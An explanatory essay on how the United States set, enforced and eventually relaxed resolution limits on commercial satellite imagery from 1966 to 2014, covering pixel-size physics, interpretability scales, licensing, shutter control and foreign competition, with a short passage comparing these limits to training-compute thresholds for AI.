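# Capability thresholds in export licensing: satellite image resolution and its lessons for AI controls

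## What does a numeric capability limit measure?

A capability threshold is a number above which a product or activity needs permission, carries duties or is banned. Governments use such thresholds to regulate technology that has both civilian and military uses. For decades, the United States limited how much detail American companies could offer in the satellite images they sold. It loosened that limit, and then largely gave it up, as foreign satellites began to offer comparable images. Similar thresholds have governed exports of computers and encryption, and newer ones apply to AI chips and the training of AI models. How well a threshold works depends partly on foreign competition and partly on how closely the quantity it measures tracks what the government is worried about.

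### Three legal forms

An export licence is permission to send a particular good, program or piece of technical knowledge to a foreign buyer. In the United States, the Commerce Control List describes the items that may need one, often with a figure for the item's own performance. For AI chips, the main figure is currently total processing performance, a measure of arithmetic speed.

Private American imaging satellites need an operating licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), an agency of the Commerce Department. The licence binds the company rather than a shipment, and its conditions can restrict what the operator collects and sells. Florini and Dehqanzada (1999), in *No More Secrets*, called this "a kind of export control with a twist". A satellite makes its images in space and may send them straight to a ground station abroad, so they may never enter the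 country controlling their export. The licences they described also let the Secretary of Commerce order an operator to limit collection or distribution while national security, international obligations or foreign policy were at risk, a power called shutter control. A resolution limit is also a licence condition, but it applies all the time.

Other thresholds require a company that crosses them to do something, such as notify a regulator or test its product, without banning anything or requiring permission. For example, a government could require AI developers to report every training run above a certain size but leave them free to sell the result to anyone. Once foreign rivals pass the threshold, a sales limit drives customers away from domestic firms and may protect little, but the regulator can still learn from required reports what firms in its territory are doing.

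### How a pixel gets its size

The usual measure of detail in a satellite image is ground sample distance (GSD), the width of ground covered by one pixel. A smaller figure means more detail. The geometry is that of similar triangles. A telescope throws an image of the ground onto a grid of light-sensitive cells, and the width of one cell stands to the focal length of the telescope as the patch of ground it sees stands to the altitude:

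GSD = altitude × pixel pitch ÷ focal length

Pixel pitch is the spacing of the cells. South Korea's KOMPSAT-3A, launched in March 2015, makes a convenient example. According to eoPortal's *KOMPSAT-3A (Korea Multi-Purpose Satellite-3A) / Arirang-3A*, it flies at 528 km with a focal length of 8.6 m. Its cells are 8.75 micrometres wide, which gives

528,000 m × 0.00000875 m ÷ 8.6 m ≈ 0.54 m

and this is the native resolution that appears in NOAA's *Remote Sensing License Tiering* (2022), a public list of what foreign satellites can supply.

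The result holds only when the camera points straight down. Crisp, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *The Benefits of Very Low Earth Orbit for Earth Observation Missions*, write the formula with the distance to the target in place of the altitude, because a tilted camera is farther from its target. KOMPSAT-3A can tilt by up to 45 degrees. At that angle the target is roughly 780 km away and the pixel grows to about 0.8 m, or more in the direction of the tilt. Altitude matters just as much. An older sister satellite, KOMPSAT-3, carries much the same camera about 150 km higher, where the formula yields a pixel of about 0.7 m. A limit on the images, unlike one on the camera, would treat the two satellites differently.

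Smaller cells cannot improve the picture for ever, because light spreads out when it passes through an opening. Even a perfect telescope turns a point of light into a small disc, and two points whose discs overlap too far merge into one. The standard formula for this diffraction limit is

finest resolvable distance ≈ 1.22 × wavelength × altitude ÷ aperture

where the aperture is the diameter of the main mirror or lens. KOMPSAT-3A has an aperture of 0.80 m. For green light, with a wavelength of 550 nanometres, the formula gives

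1.22 × 0.00000055 m × 528,000 m ÷ 0.80 m ≈ 0.44 m

The coarser of the two figures determines the resolution the system achieves, as *Scalability in Simulating a Large-Aperture, Fresnel Zone Plate Lens* (2026) explains for a proposed space telescope. In green light, the detector cells limit KOMPSAT-3A, and its optics could resolve slightly finer detail. But its black-and-white channel covers 450 to 900 nanometres, where the diffraction limit rises from 0.36 m to 0.72 m. Above roughly 670 nanometres, the optics become the constraint. Both figures are best cases. *HAPS through the Lens of Satellites and UAVs* (2026), a survey of high-altitude aircraft and balloons, notes that pointing jitter and detector noise may degrade an image before diffraction does.

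Diffraction also kept fine detail expensive. To reach 0.25 m in green light from the same orbit, KOMPSAT-3A would need a mirror about 1.4 m across. It could instead keep its present mirror and drop to about 300 km, but atmospheric drag there quickly brings a satellite down unless an engine compensates.

The company that sells KOMPSAT-3A images advertises them at 0.40 m. According to eoPortal, this figure comes from oversampling, in which processing on the ground produces a file with finer pixels than the camera recorded. NOAA lists the satellite at 0.40 m, with the raw 0.54 m in brackets, although the American rules for which the list is used refer to unenhanced data. Whether the satellite is finer than a half-metre limit therefore depends on which figure the limit refers to.

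### What each resolution reveals

The number of pixels that fall on an object equals its area divided by the square of the ground sample distance (GSD), the width of ground that one pixel covers. Halving the GSD therefore quadruples the number of pixels. A truck 5 m long and 2 m wide covers ten pixels at a GSD of 1 m and forty at 0.5 m. At 10 m, it fills a tenth of one pixel and can't be distinguished, because the pixel averages it with its surroundings.

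Image analysts rate what this means in practice on the National Imagery Interpretability Rating Scale (NIIRS), which runs from 0 to 9 and defines each level by the tasks an analyst can perform. The table draws on the version in *National Image Interpretability Rating Scales*, a page of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

| Resolution | Pixels on a 5 × 2 m truck | What an analyst can recognise |
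|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.1 | A medium-sized port; runways as distinct from taxiways at a large airfield |
| 2 m | 2.5 | Large fighter aircraft by type; tracked vehicles by general type, when in groups; an open missile silo door |
| 1 m | 10 | Deployed tactical missile systems by type, such as a Scud; whether a radar sits on a vehicle or a trailer |
| 0.5 m | 40 | The model of a small or medium helicopter; the spare tyre on a medium-sized truck |
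| 0.25 m | 160 | Fairings on a fighter aircraft; ladders and vents on an electronics van; single railway sleepers |

The scale corresponds only loosely to GSD because it sorts images by ground resolved distance, the smallest detail a viewer can separate. Blur and noise usually make this distance larger than the GSD, so a satellite with a 1 m GSD may well produce images that belong one row higher in the table.

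*Secrets for Sale* (Dehqanzada and Florini, 2000) lists the resolution needed for each task by type of target. An analyst needs about 1.5 m to detect a vehicle, 0.6 m to tell its general type and 0.3 m to identify it precisely. For aircraft, the figures are 4.5, 1.5 and 1 m. An analyst can detect surface ships at 7.5 to 15 m. For vehicles, these figures require finer resolution than the NIIRS, under which an analyst can tell the general type at around 2 m, but only for vehicles in groups, where the formation helps.

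Neither list shows a sudden jump in what an analyst can see. Each NIIRS level needs detail roughly twice as fine as the one before and makes a few more things visible. At 1 m, an analyst can detect a truck but not tell what type it is, yet can identify an aircraft precisely. Whoever sets the limit is therefore choosing which secrets to protect, but a rule that gives only a single figure does not record that choice.

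Coarse images also have military uses, since observing large fixed sites does not require half-metre resolution. A 2000 monograph by Florini and Dehqanzada reports some evidence that Iraq used 10 m images from the French SPOT satellites to plan attacks during its war with Iran and before it invaded Kuwait in 1990. In 1999 the two had thought that civilian imagery at 10 m or worse could give only very limited military information. Germany's foreign intelligence service used SPOT images in 1987 to publicise the building of a chemical weapons plant at Rabta in Libya.

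### Radar, timing and colour

GSD works for cameras but is a poor measure of radar resolution. An ordinary radar obeys the same diffraction formula as a telescope, but its waves are far longer than light waves. Crisp and colleagues calculate that a radar with a 5 cm wavelength and a 1 m antenna would resolve nothing smaller than 18.3 km from an altitude of 300 km. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) overcomes this limit by combining the echoes it receives as the satellite moves, which imitates a much longer antenna. Along the line of flight, its finest resolution is half the length of the real antenna, whatever the altitude, so a smaller antenna gives a sharper picture. Across the line of flight, resolution depends on the length of the radar pulse and the viewing angle. Altitude still affects image quality, because the signal-to-noise ratio falls with the cube of the distance.

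Two radar images with the same nominal resolution can differ a good deal in what they show, because one may be much noisier. NOAA therefore rates radar in bits per square metre, a figure that combines the radar's bandwidth on the ground with its signal-to-noise ratio. NOAA lists the same resolution for the Finnish ICEYE satellites and the German-Spanish TerraSAR-X group, 0.5 m in one direction and 0.25 m in the other, but rates ICEYE at 23 bits per square metre and the TerraSAR-X group at 39.

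Cameras have a version of this problem. According to *National imagery interpretability rating scales (NIIRS)* (1997), the NIIRS was created because simple physical measures such as resolution did not predict how useful an image would be. Even a perfect measure of a single image's usefulness would leave out how often the satellite returns. KOMPSAT-3A needs about seven days to see the same place again without tilting far. China's Jilin-1 constellation had 64 satellites in August 2022, and HEAD Aerospace, a company that distributes its images, advertised a new image every 15 minutes through much of the morning, at 0.5 to 1.2 m resolution. Jilin-1 is more useful than KOMPSAT-3A for following a column of tanks, but a limit on GSD alone would rank it equal or lower.

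Colour adds a different kind of information. Panchromatic sensors record one broad band of light and produce black-and-white pictures. Multispectral sensors separate a handful of bands, and hyperspectral sensors separate dozens or hundreds, enough to give clues to what a surface is made of. Dehqanzada and Florini note that analysts can use hyperspectral images to distinguish green plastic or cut foliage from living plants, which defeats much camouflage. Yet these sensors often have pixels tens of metres wide. NOAA therefore considers spectral bands, revisit rate and the local time of imaging as well as resolution when it compares two systems.

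### Measuring what goes in

Despite these faults, GSD describes an output, the picture a customer receives, whereas the number most often proposed for AI, training compute, describes an input. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb for language models is to multiply the number of adjustable values in the model by the number of text fragments it trains on, and then by six, so 100 billion values and 10 trillion fragments come to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training compute appeals to regulators largely because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. The closest equivalent on a satellite is the diameter of the mirror, which a fixed law of optics relates to the best possible picture. No law that firm relates training compute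 to ability, and the relation keeps shifting with algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that lets a model reach a given ability with less compute.

### Foreign availability and unilateral limits

Foreign availability is the condition in which a buyer can get a comparable product from suppliers outside the regulating state's control. US export rules, published in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), set four criteria for it. The item must be available in fact, come from a non-US source, exist in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective, and be of comparable quality, which covers function, technical approach, performance thresholds and service life. The President can override a finding of foreign availability on national security grounds and keep the item under control, but must then actively negotiate with the supplying governments to end the foreign supply.

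The words "in fact" matter a great deal in that test. India's Cartosat-3 satellite takes pictures at a resolution of 0.25 m, finer than any foreign system NOAA counted as available in 2022. NOAA left it out because outsiders could hardly get the data.

A unilateral limit is one that a state or company applies without matching restrictions by its rivals. The U.S. Code, the compiled federal statutes, states that multilateral export controls are the most effective kind, and that unilateral controls on items widely available from foreign sources are generally less effective. For most destinations, the regulations on foreign availability ordinarily do not count a foreign product as available if the supplying country controls it in cooperation with the United States and sells it only under a comparable licence. A limit shared by the main suppliers can therefore remain in place after foreign equivalents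 appear, while a unilateral limit lasts as long as rivals cannot make the product or choose not to sell it.

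## How did the United States set and enforce limits on image resolution?

The United States first limited the detail in civilian satellite images in 1966, when no other country was selling such images. Over the next four decades it relaxed the limit from 20 m to half a metre. From 1988 on, officials considered what foreign suppliers sold or were about to sell each time they changed the limit.

| Date | Resolution allowed | Who decided | Best foreign images then on sale |
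|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 20 m, for civilian government programmes | A committee of federal agencies | None |
| 1978 | 10 m or finer only with special justification | President Carter | None |
| 1988 | No fixed figure | President Reagan | Soviet, 5 m |
| By January 1993 | 3 m, in WorldView's licence | First Bush administration | Russian, 5 m, with 2 to 3 m on the way |
| 1994 | 1 m, in two licences | Clinton administration | Russian, 2 m |
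| By 2003 | 0.5 m, for customers other than the US government | Clinton administration; the second Bush administration kept it | Russian, about 1.5 m (1999) |

### The ten-metre rule

In July 1966 a committee of officials recommended that civilian programmes take no images finer than 20 m. Staff of NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs American spy satellites, reviewed the policy in 1975. The United States and the Soviet Union tolerated each other's spy satellites, and neither admitted to having any. The Defense Department feared that open photography of other countries by civilian satellites would provoke diplomatic protests and that these might lead to restrictions on spy satellites too. It also worried about giving away camera technology and pictures of military value. NASA, by contrast, thought that if the United States stopped publishing its civilian images, other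 governments would suspect its motives and might object to everything it did in space.

The limit restricted little at the time. Landsat 1, the first American satellite for surveying land, was launched in 1972 and took images with pixels about 80 m wide. When NASA wanted to fly a camera with 10 m resolution on its Skylab space station, the committee waived the limit and let NASA publish the pictures.

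The National Security Council Under Secretaries Committee's *Policy on Remote Earth Imagery*, a review for President Ford, proposed a new threshold of 10 m, with finer images considered case by case. President Carter adopted much the same threshold in 1978. The White House's *Presidential Directive/NSC–37* allowed federal agencies to take civilian images at 10 m or finer only "under controls", after justifying the need and weighing it against national security and foreign policy. Officials classified the paragraph containing this threshold, and an older public version of the directive omits it.

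Later accounts describe a stricter rule than the 1978 text contains. Richelson (2012) wrote in *Commercial Satellite Imagery and National Security* that the United States restricted commercial satellites to 33 feet (10 m) or worse, and the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported a ban on private companies. The 1978 text bans nothing outright, and its figure applies to federal agencies. Private satellites needed government authorisation under a separate clause that gave no figure. Officials may well have held companies to 10 m in practice, since the Carter White House issued two more directives on civilian space policy in 1978 and 1979. In either case, companies could not read the rule that applied to them.

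### Foreign images come on the market

France's first SPOT satellite, launched in 1986, took black-and-white images at 10 m, the same resolution as the American limit. These were the best civilian satellite images available, according to a 1987 study of newsgathering from space by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of Congress. SPOT photographed a strip 60 km wide, and the office calculated that the same number of detector cells covering a 20 km strip would have given a resolution of 3.3 m. France had considered a sharper system but postponed it, partly because of the cost. The resolution of the best foreign images in 1987 was therefore a poor measure of what foreign engineers could build.

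Experts already disagreed about whether American limits could work. Some told the office that news companies would buy images from foreign operators if they could not get them at home. Others thought that tight budgets, weaker technology or foreign governments' rules might keep the resolution of foreign systems low. They argued that, with a little coordination between governments, the United States could hold back very sharp images for a good while.

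Reagan dropped the ten-metre rule in a space policy signed on 5 January 1988. The Soviet Union was by then selling images at 5 m, and Time magazine attributed the change to competition from Soviet and French cameras. Newspapers reported the change on 21 January, and the White House published a summary, *Presidential Directive on National Space Policy* (1988), on 11 February. The summary committed the government to encouraging commercial systems "competitive with or superior to" foreign ones, but gave no new resolution limit.

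Yet no high-resolution American commercial satellite followed. Under a 1984 law, a private operator still needed a licence from the Secretary of Commerce, who had to protect national security, and nobody had settled what that required. In January 1987 the Defense Department was still looking for "clear, defendable standards", according to the Interagency Group/Countermeasures (Policy)'s *Civil Satellite Remote-Sensing Programs* (1987). Officials could keep a satellite off the market without setting a resolution limit, by delaying the application indefinitely. Reason's *Pix in Space* reports that Itek Optical Systems, a Massachusetts company, applied to the State Department for a licence in June 1991 and was still waiting three years later.

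### The 1992 Act and the first licences

The Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992 replaced the 1984 law and gave the Secretary of Commerce 120 days to decide on an application, but it set no resolution limit. Brian Dailey had coordinated the first Bush administration's position on the bill. In a debate of about 1995, he recalled that the main issue had been how to control images in a crisis or war, more than how sharp they were (Dailey and McGaffigan, *US Commercial Satellite Export Control Policy*).

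The Bush administration granted one licence, to WorldView Imaging of California, for a satellite with a resolution of 3 m. Thompson (2007), in *A Political History of U.S. Commercial Remote Sensing, 1984-2007*, compares this with the 10 m of France's SPOT. At 3 m, an image has about eleven times as many pixels on any object. But by then Russia, whose government needed hard currency, was selling sharper images than France, taken by satellites built for the Cold War. By 1994, customers could buy them at 2 m, according to Brown (1994) in *International Peace Through the Free Market*.

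The Clinton administration went further and in 1994 approved two satellites with 1 m resolution, one for Lockheed's venture Space Imaging and one for a rival, Eyeglass International. John McMahon of Lockheed had told the Senate intelligence committee that 1 m images were coming anyway and the only question was whether Americans or foreigners would supply them. There was still a limit on resolution, as the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that the CIA had made clear it would not allow the sale of images as detailed as those from its own satellites, whose resolution was thought to be a few inches.

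No foreign product on sale matched 1 m resolution, and the Russian 2 m images were weaker competition than their resolution suggests. In April 1995, the American Society for Photogrammetry and Remote Sensing (ASPRS) still described commercial satellite images as generally no finer than 10 m. Dehqanzada and Florini noted that many Russian satellites still used film, which usually had to come back to Earth for developing, while a digital camera could deliver images within minutes. Russian film was therefore weak evidence for licensing digital images at 1 m under the export rules, which required foreign products to be of comparable quality and available in sufficient quantity. Lockheed was forecasting foreign competition, and the United States was trying to get ahead of it.

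### The presumption in PDD-23

Presidential Decision Directive 23 (PDD-23), which Clinton signed on 9 March 1994, allowed officials to base licensing decisions on forecasts of what the world market would offer. The text, the White House's *US Policy on Foreign Access to Remote Sensing Space Capabilities* (1994), contains no resolution figure. It created a presumption in favour of systems whose performance and image quality "are available or are planned for availability in the world marketplace".

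The directive's examples were SPOT and Landsat, which then had resolutions of 10 m and 30 m respectively. The presumption extended to 2 m because Russia already sold images that sharp. The word "planned" could extend it to 0.75 m, because Russia had announced that it could produce images at that resolution and meant to sell them some day. Dailey recalled that the Senate intelligence committee took this announcement into account in 1993. An American company could therefore cite a competitor's plans even if the competitor never carried them out. A company that wanted to offer finer resolution than foreign competitors sold or planned to sell could still apply, but without the presumption.

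Officials therefore made foreign supply part of the licensing rule, alongside security concerns, before the first satellite with 1 m resolution flew.

Samuel Berger of the National Security Council staff set out the reasons in a memo to Clinton. Farmers, city planners, oil companies and others wanted the images, and the Commerce Department expected a market of $5 billion to $15 billion by the turn of the century. Satellite imaging had spread to many countries and, he wrote, "the US lead is eroding". This spread left fewer intelligence methods truly secret, so it was harder to justify withholding exports. Berger acknowledged that the government had until then not encouraged private American systems that would sell high-quality images. The public announcement, the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1994), put jobs and business opportunities first.

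Clinton also ordered the State Department to work out how to approach potential foreign suppliers about "possible mutual constraints" on access. This instruction appeared in the secret text but not in the public fact sheet. If talks with suppliers had succeeded, the American limits would no longer have been unilateral.

### Dailey against McGaffigan

Dailey and Edward McGaffigan, a physicist who advised Senator Jeff Bingaman, disagreed mainly over whether such an agreement was possible. Dailey was sure that sharp images would reach the open market. In his view, Washington could still decide whether American companies would dominate that market, which would also preserve the skills of spy-satellite builders while defence budgets shrank. He thought a market under American control would threaten the United States far less than one under foreign control, but that customers would go to suppliers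 without such conditions if Washington could cut off images too freely. He argued against an international agreement by pointing out that terrorists also used telephones, which nobody proposed to put under an arms control regime.

McGaffigan doubted that Congress had ever made a considered choice. The 1992 Act had passed without a floor debate or a recorded vote, and staff of the armed services committees had thought it was a bill about Landsat. He also objected that NOAA both licensed and promoted the industry. Opinion in the Senate had shifted by 1994, when 64 senators protested against Eyeglass's plan for a ground station in Saudi Arabia. A special limit on images of Israel came later.

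McGaffigan based his case for an agreement on a forecast of who the suppliers and customers would be. He said the true list of suppliers was "just France, Israel, and Russia", with Japan and India perhaps joining in the longer run. All these governments placed security limits on their own high-resolution satellites. Suppliers' agreements work best when there are few suppliers and entry is expensive, and governments had made them work for nuclear and missile technology, which had more suppliers. McGaffigan also expected the main customers to be foreign armies and intelligence services. Such buyers would not let the lowest-priced supplier take the whole market, so American firms could not count on driving out their competitors. He predicted "with high confidence" that an international regime would come.

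His list proved accurate for some years. When Space Imaging launched its 1 m satellite, IKONOS, in September 1999, a Russian-American venture was selling Russian images at about 1.5 m, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Commercial Satellite Imagery Comes of Age*. An Israeli-American venture launched a 1.8 m satellite in December 2000. By January 2002, India also had a 1 m satellite and France planned one at 2.5 m, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Remote Sensing by Satellite*. McGaffigan had named all four foreign countries. American companies still led. In September 2003, DigitalGlobe's QuickBird, at 0.61 m, was the sharpest commercial satellite in the world, according to Satellite Today's *Remote Sensing Policy Stirs Debate* (2003).

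In the longer run, McGaffigan was wrong. Dehqanzada and Florini had already counted at least eleven companies from five countries that expected to have high-resolution satellites in orbit by 2003, and they thought so many governments were unlikely to agree. South Korea, China and Finland, none of them on McGaffigan's list, all later had satellites whose images were sold at resolutions of around half a metre to a metre. The Aerospace Corporation (2018) published a table of high-resolution systems and noted that extending it to 3 m resolution would add at least five radar satellites and more than 20 optical ones.

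This does not show that a suppliers' agreement would have failed. McGaffigan wanted one while the list of suppliers was short, and it stayed short for most of a decade. He complained that nobody in the executive branch seemed to have thought about what a regime might look like. He may not have known of the unpublished instruction to the State Department, but it led to no general agreement. Richelson wrote in 2012 that foreign operators had no obligation to follow American resolution limits. An agreement among four or five suppliers might have worked for several years, but it would have had to admit new suppliers quickly to last longer.

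Dailey's commercial forecast was also wrong at first. He had expected the market to "explode" once good digital images appeared, but the Congressional Research Service reported that in early 2002 no owner of a commercial imaging satellite was making a profit, and aerial photography had about 90% of the market. McGaffigan had come closer in expecting governments to be the main buyers, though the largest buyer was his own government.

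### Half a metre and the 2003 policy

The limit changed again before the first 1 m satellite had made any money. USA Today, as quoted in *Bush Eases Controls on Spy Satellites* (2003), put the limit under Clinton's policies at about 20 inches, or half a metre, too coarse to show a person. American industry was planning a half-metre satellite for 2004. On resolution, the United States was well ahead of foreign sellers.

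In 2003 President George W. Bush replaced PDD-23, Clinton's policy. Under Clinton, an applicant had the strongest case when its system matched what foreign suppliers sold or planned. Bush's policy encouraged companies to build systems superior to any current or planned foreign ones. It also directed federal agencies to rely more heavily on commercial images, according to *Private Satellite Imaging For the Public Sector* (Mark, 2003). This gave the government its own reason to want sharper satellites. The policy made satellite technology easier to export, subject to approval by defence and foreign policy officials. In return, the government could reserve the best resolution and the fastest delivery for itself.

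USA Today described the change as letting companies capture images that showed people on the ground. NOAA's *Licensing of Private Land Remote-Sensing Space Systems* (2006) shows that licences still barred companies from selling black-and-white images finer than 0.5 m to customers other than the US government. The limit now applied to sales, so satellites could take sharper images than companies could sell to those customers. By 2012, according to Richelson, DigitalGlobe's WorldView-2 was taking images at 18 inches (0.46 m), and the planned GeoEye-2 was to reach 13 inches (0.33 m). The half-metre limit on sales lasted until 2014.

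### Enforcing the limits

Enforcement began with the licence application. The Commerce Department issued licences after consulting the Defense, State and Interior departments and the intelligence agencies. Berger's memo recorded a dispute over whether the Secretary of Commerce could grant a licence once Defense or State had decided what conditions national security required, and Clinton deliberately left the question open in his directive.

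The licence conditions from these reviews were mostly unpublished. Companies could mark their filings as proprietary, and the public saw only a summary of each application. When a commenter asked NOAA to specify when a company could sell images finer than half a metre, the agency refused, saying the criteria would probably change. It said the government reviewed licence conditions from time to time and told the affected companies of any changes. Officials could therefore adjust a limit without a public rulemaking, but investors had little way of knowing what images a company would be allowed to sell from a satellite five years from launch.

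An operator whose satellite was sharper than the sales limit had to degrade its images before selling them. Software on the ground lays a coarser grid over the original image and computes each larger pixel from the smaller ones it covers. A truck 5 m long and 2 m wide covers about 47 pixels at WorldView-2's resolution of 0.46 m and 40 at the 0.5 m sold to ordinary customers, who therefore lost about 15% of the pixels. At GeoEye-2's planned 0.33 m, the truck would cover about 92 pixels, and those customers would lose more than half. Buyers can't recover the lost detail from the degraded file, but the operator can keep the original, and the US government could have it at full sharpness. Because the limit was applied in processing and not in the camera, officials could relax it without waiting for a new satellite.

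A second condition required operators of systems sharper than 0.82 m to hold images for 24 hours before releasing them to customers the government had not approved. IKONOS, the first of the 1 m satellites, had a resolution of exactly 0.82 m, so the delay applied only to its sharper successors. A day's delay matters little for mapping, but a column of tanks can move in that time. Companies could ask for waivers, again under criteria that NOAA declined to publish.

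Companies degraded and delayed their own images, so the government needed ways to check that they complied. PDD-23 required each licensee to keep a year's record of everything it had ordered its satellite to photograph, and to let officials see it. A licensee also needed approval to alter the system's characteristics and had to notify the government of important deals with foreign customers. NOAA's *Licensing of Private Land Remote-Sensing Space Systems* (2000) required licensees to be able to override, from American territory, any command that a foreign ground station sent to the satellite. NOAA carried out annual compliance audits and could impose civil penalties. Its rules also covered foreign operators with substantial American connections, such as a launch on an American rocket, but not foreign companies that used their own countries' rockets and ground stations.

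### Shutter control and the war in Afghanistan

The power of shutter control developed alongside the resolution limits. Carter's 1978 directive allowed the Pentagon to pay for equipment on some civilian satellites to keep an enemy from using them in a national emergency. In March 1987, according to the Washington Times' *Media fear coming rules on satellites* (1987), the Commerce Department was about to issue rules that would let the government order a satellite to stop taking pictures. PDD-23 made the power a condition of every licence. The Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of State would judge when the country's interests were at risk, and the Secretary of Commerce would then decide whether to restrict the operator. After the Defense Department objected, Berger's staff added a last-minute provision letting cabinet members who disagreed appeal to the President.

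News organisations and satellite companies disliked government orders restricting satellite imaging. The Office of Technology Assessment had warned in 1987 that courts might treat such an order as prior restraint (censorship before publication), which the Constitution permits only to prevent direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country or its people. NOAA's 2000 rule addressed some of the criticism. Any restriction was to cover the smallest area and shortest time necessary, and officials were to consider milder measures first, such as delaying or encrypting the images. But the agency refused to define the circumstances that would justify an order, and it refused again in 2006.

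The first obvious occasion to use shutter control came in October 2001, when the United States began bombing Afghanistan. IKONOS could photograph the war zone at 0.82 m, and Space Imaging could sell the pictures. The National Imagery and Mapping Agency, the Pentagon's mapping arm, bought exclusive rights to all IKONOS images of the area for 30 days, so the government did not use shutter control. The agency renewed the contract in November for another 30 days. During that time, Space Imaging could release images only with the government's approval.

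The Congressional Research Service concluded that the purchase had avoided a probable court challenge. The purchase also brought the company revenue, whereas an order would have cost it sales. This mattered because the industry was losing money and the government was its largest customer. But the purchase worked because the government had only one seller to deal with. QuickBird reached orbit that same October, and the contract did not cover the 1.8 m Israeli-American satellite or any foreign system. If operators in several countries had had high-resolution satellites, the Pentagon would have had to buy from each of them, and some might have refused to sell.

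## Why were the half-metre limits dropped?

By 2013 American companies faced a half-metre limit on both satellite photographs and satellite radar images. The United States loosened the limit on photographs in 2014, about seven years before a foreign company sold any as sharp as the new limit allowed. It kept the limit on radar images for more than six years after a European company announced images sharper than it allowed. Neither case fits well with the usual account, in which the limits fell once foreign suppliers caught up.

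### DigitalGlobe asks for a quarter of a metre

DigitalGlobe, a company in Longmont, Colorado, asked for the change. It began in 1992 as WorldView Imaging, which held the first licence for a high-resolution satellite. In January 2013 it absorbed GeoEye, its only American rival. GeoEye had been in trouble since 2012, when the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the successor to the Pentagon's mapping agency, abandoned a ten-year contract with it because of budget cuts.

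On 14 May 2013 DigitalGlobe asked NOAA for permission to sell images at 0.25 m to any customer. Kessler's *Leadership in the Remote Sensing Satellite Industry*, written for NOAA around 2008, had already described a 0.5 m limit for general sale and a 0.25 m limit for foreign governments that Washington had approved one by one.

The petition was secret, but the company's executives argued for it in public. Walter Scott, the founder, told Marks in *Satellite Firms Want Rules Eased for Intel-Quality Images* that more customers would share the cost of the images, so intelligence agencies would pay less for them. A single contract with one of those agencies, the NGA, had supplied about 35% of the company's revenue in the previous year. Scott also said the limit felt like "closing the barn door after the cows are out" because so many satellites were outside American control.

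DigitalGlobe had a more pressing reason in its factory. Its next satellite, WorldView-3, cost $650 million and would take black-and-white images at 0.31 m. Degrading them to 0.5 m would have made each pixel cover

(0.50 ÷ 0.31)² ≈ 2.6

times as much ground. Ordinary customers would have lost about 62% of the pixels, compared with about 15% for the older WorldView-2. The limit had cost the company little when it was set in 2000, because the best commercial cameras then managed only about 0.8 m. It became expensive because American cameras improved.

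### The decision of 2014

NOAA told the company that it would need more than the usual 120 days. In November 2013, with the request still pending, the Senate Intelligence Committee addressed it in its *Report to Accompany S. 1681, the Intelligence Authorization Act* (2013). The report "encourages" intelligence officials to review the request promptly but does not tell them what to decide. SpacePolicyOnline's *Senate Intelligence Committee Recommends Relaxing Commercial Satellite Imagery Limits* (2013) first described this more strongly, as a recommendation to relax the limit, and other outlets did the same.

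The committee's reasons nonetheless favoured approval. It wrote that American companies could do more for national security at lower cost, and that foreign companies "may soon" match or beat half a metre. Once they came close, the limit would put American companies at a disadvantage and might harm an industry the government needed. In the same document, the committee ordered a study of whether long contracts with commercial operators would be cheaper than building more government satellites.

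In April 2014 James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, announced that the intelligence agencies had agreed to support sharper sales, and they sent their recommendation to the White House. The Commerce, State, Defense and Treasury departments were also reviewing the request. DigitalGlobe announced the approval on 11 June. According to SpaceNews, it came in two stages:

- The company could immediately sell the best images from its existing satellites to anyone. The sharpest of these, GeoEye-1, had a resolution of 0.41 m.
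- Six months after WorldView-3 became operational, the company could sell black-and-white images at up to 0.25 m and colour images at up to 1 m.

WorldView-3 was launched on 13 August 2014. DigitalGlobe notified NOAA that the satellite had reached initial operational capability on 21 August, while calibration was still under way, so the six months ended on 21 February 2015. SpaceNews had assumed three months of testing, which would have put the sharpest images on sale in mid-May. Until 21 February, as DigitalGlobe (2014) explained when it published its first pictures of Madrid, the public could see them only at 0.40 m.

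The new limit was finer than anything WorldView-3 could record, so DigitalGlobe could now sell the satellite's black-and-white images at full resolution. But NOAA restricted its shortwave infrared images, which can reveal minerals and plant species, to 7.5 m while it studied the sensor for six months. In June 2016 two committee chairmen in the House of Representatives complained that the company was still waiting for permission to sell sharper ones, according to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee. DigitalGlobe could not point to a foreign rival in this case, because it advertised WorldView-3 as the first commercial satellite with several shortwave infrared bands.

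### What foreign companies were selling

*Updating National Policy on Commercial Remote Sensing* (Vedda, 2017) lists foreign satellites with a resolution of 1 m or better. The table shows the sharpest camera satellites on that list that were in orbit in June 2014, followed by the next two to reach about half a metre.

| Satellite | Country | Launch | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| EROS B | Israel | April 2006 | 0.7 m |
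| Pléiades 1A and 1B | France | December 2011 and 2012 | 0.7 m |
| KOMPSAT-3 | South Korea | May 2012 | 0.7 m |
| Cartosat-2B | India | July 2010 | 0.8 m |
| Resurs-P1 | Russia | June 2013 | 0.9 m |
| *After the American decision* | | | |
| ASNARO | Japan | November 2014 | 0.5 m |
| KOMPSAT-3A | South Korea | March 2015 | 0.55 m |

When the United States gave up its old limit, no foreign camera satellite on Vedda's list had reached it, let alone the new one. A truck 5 m long and 2 m wide covers about 20 pixels in a 0.7 m image and 104 in one from WorldView-3, about five times as many. When the satellite was launched, DigitalGlobe promised "5 times the clarity" of its nearest competitor. Yet in November 2013 DigitalGlobe's head of government relations had told SpaceNews that half-metre resolution "is being outdone around the world". That was true of aircraft and one radar system, but not of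 the camera satellites on Vedda's list.

Many buyers also considered foreign images inferior. The Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, surveyed 98 organisations that used commercial satellite images or supported those who did. In *Consumers of U.S. Commercial Electro-Optical (EO) Satellite Imagery* (2013), it reported that 44% of those who answered the question expected worse image quality if they could buy only from foreign suppliers. Among companies that sold or resold images, the figure was 67%. The bureau called the French Pléiades satellites a challenge to American leadership, but only because their resolution was close to half a metre.

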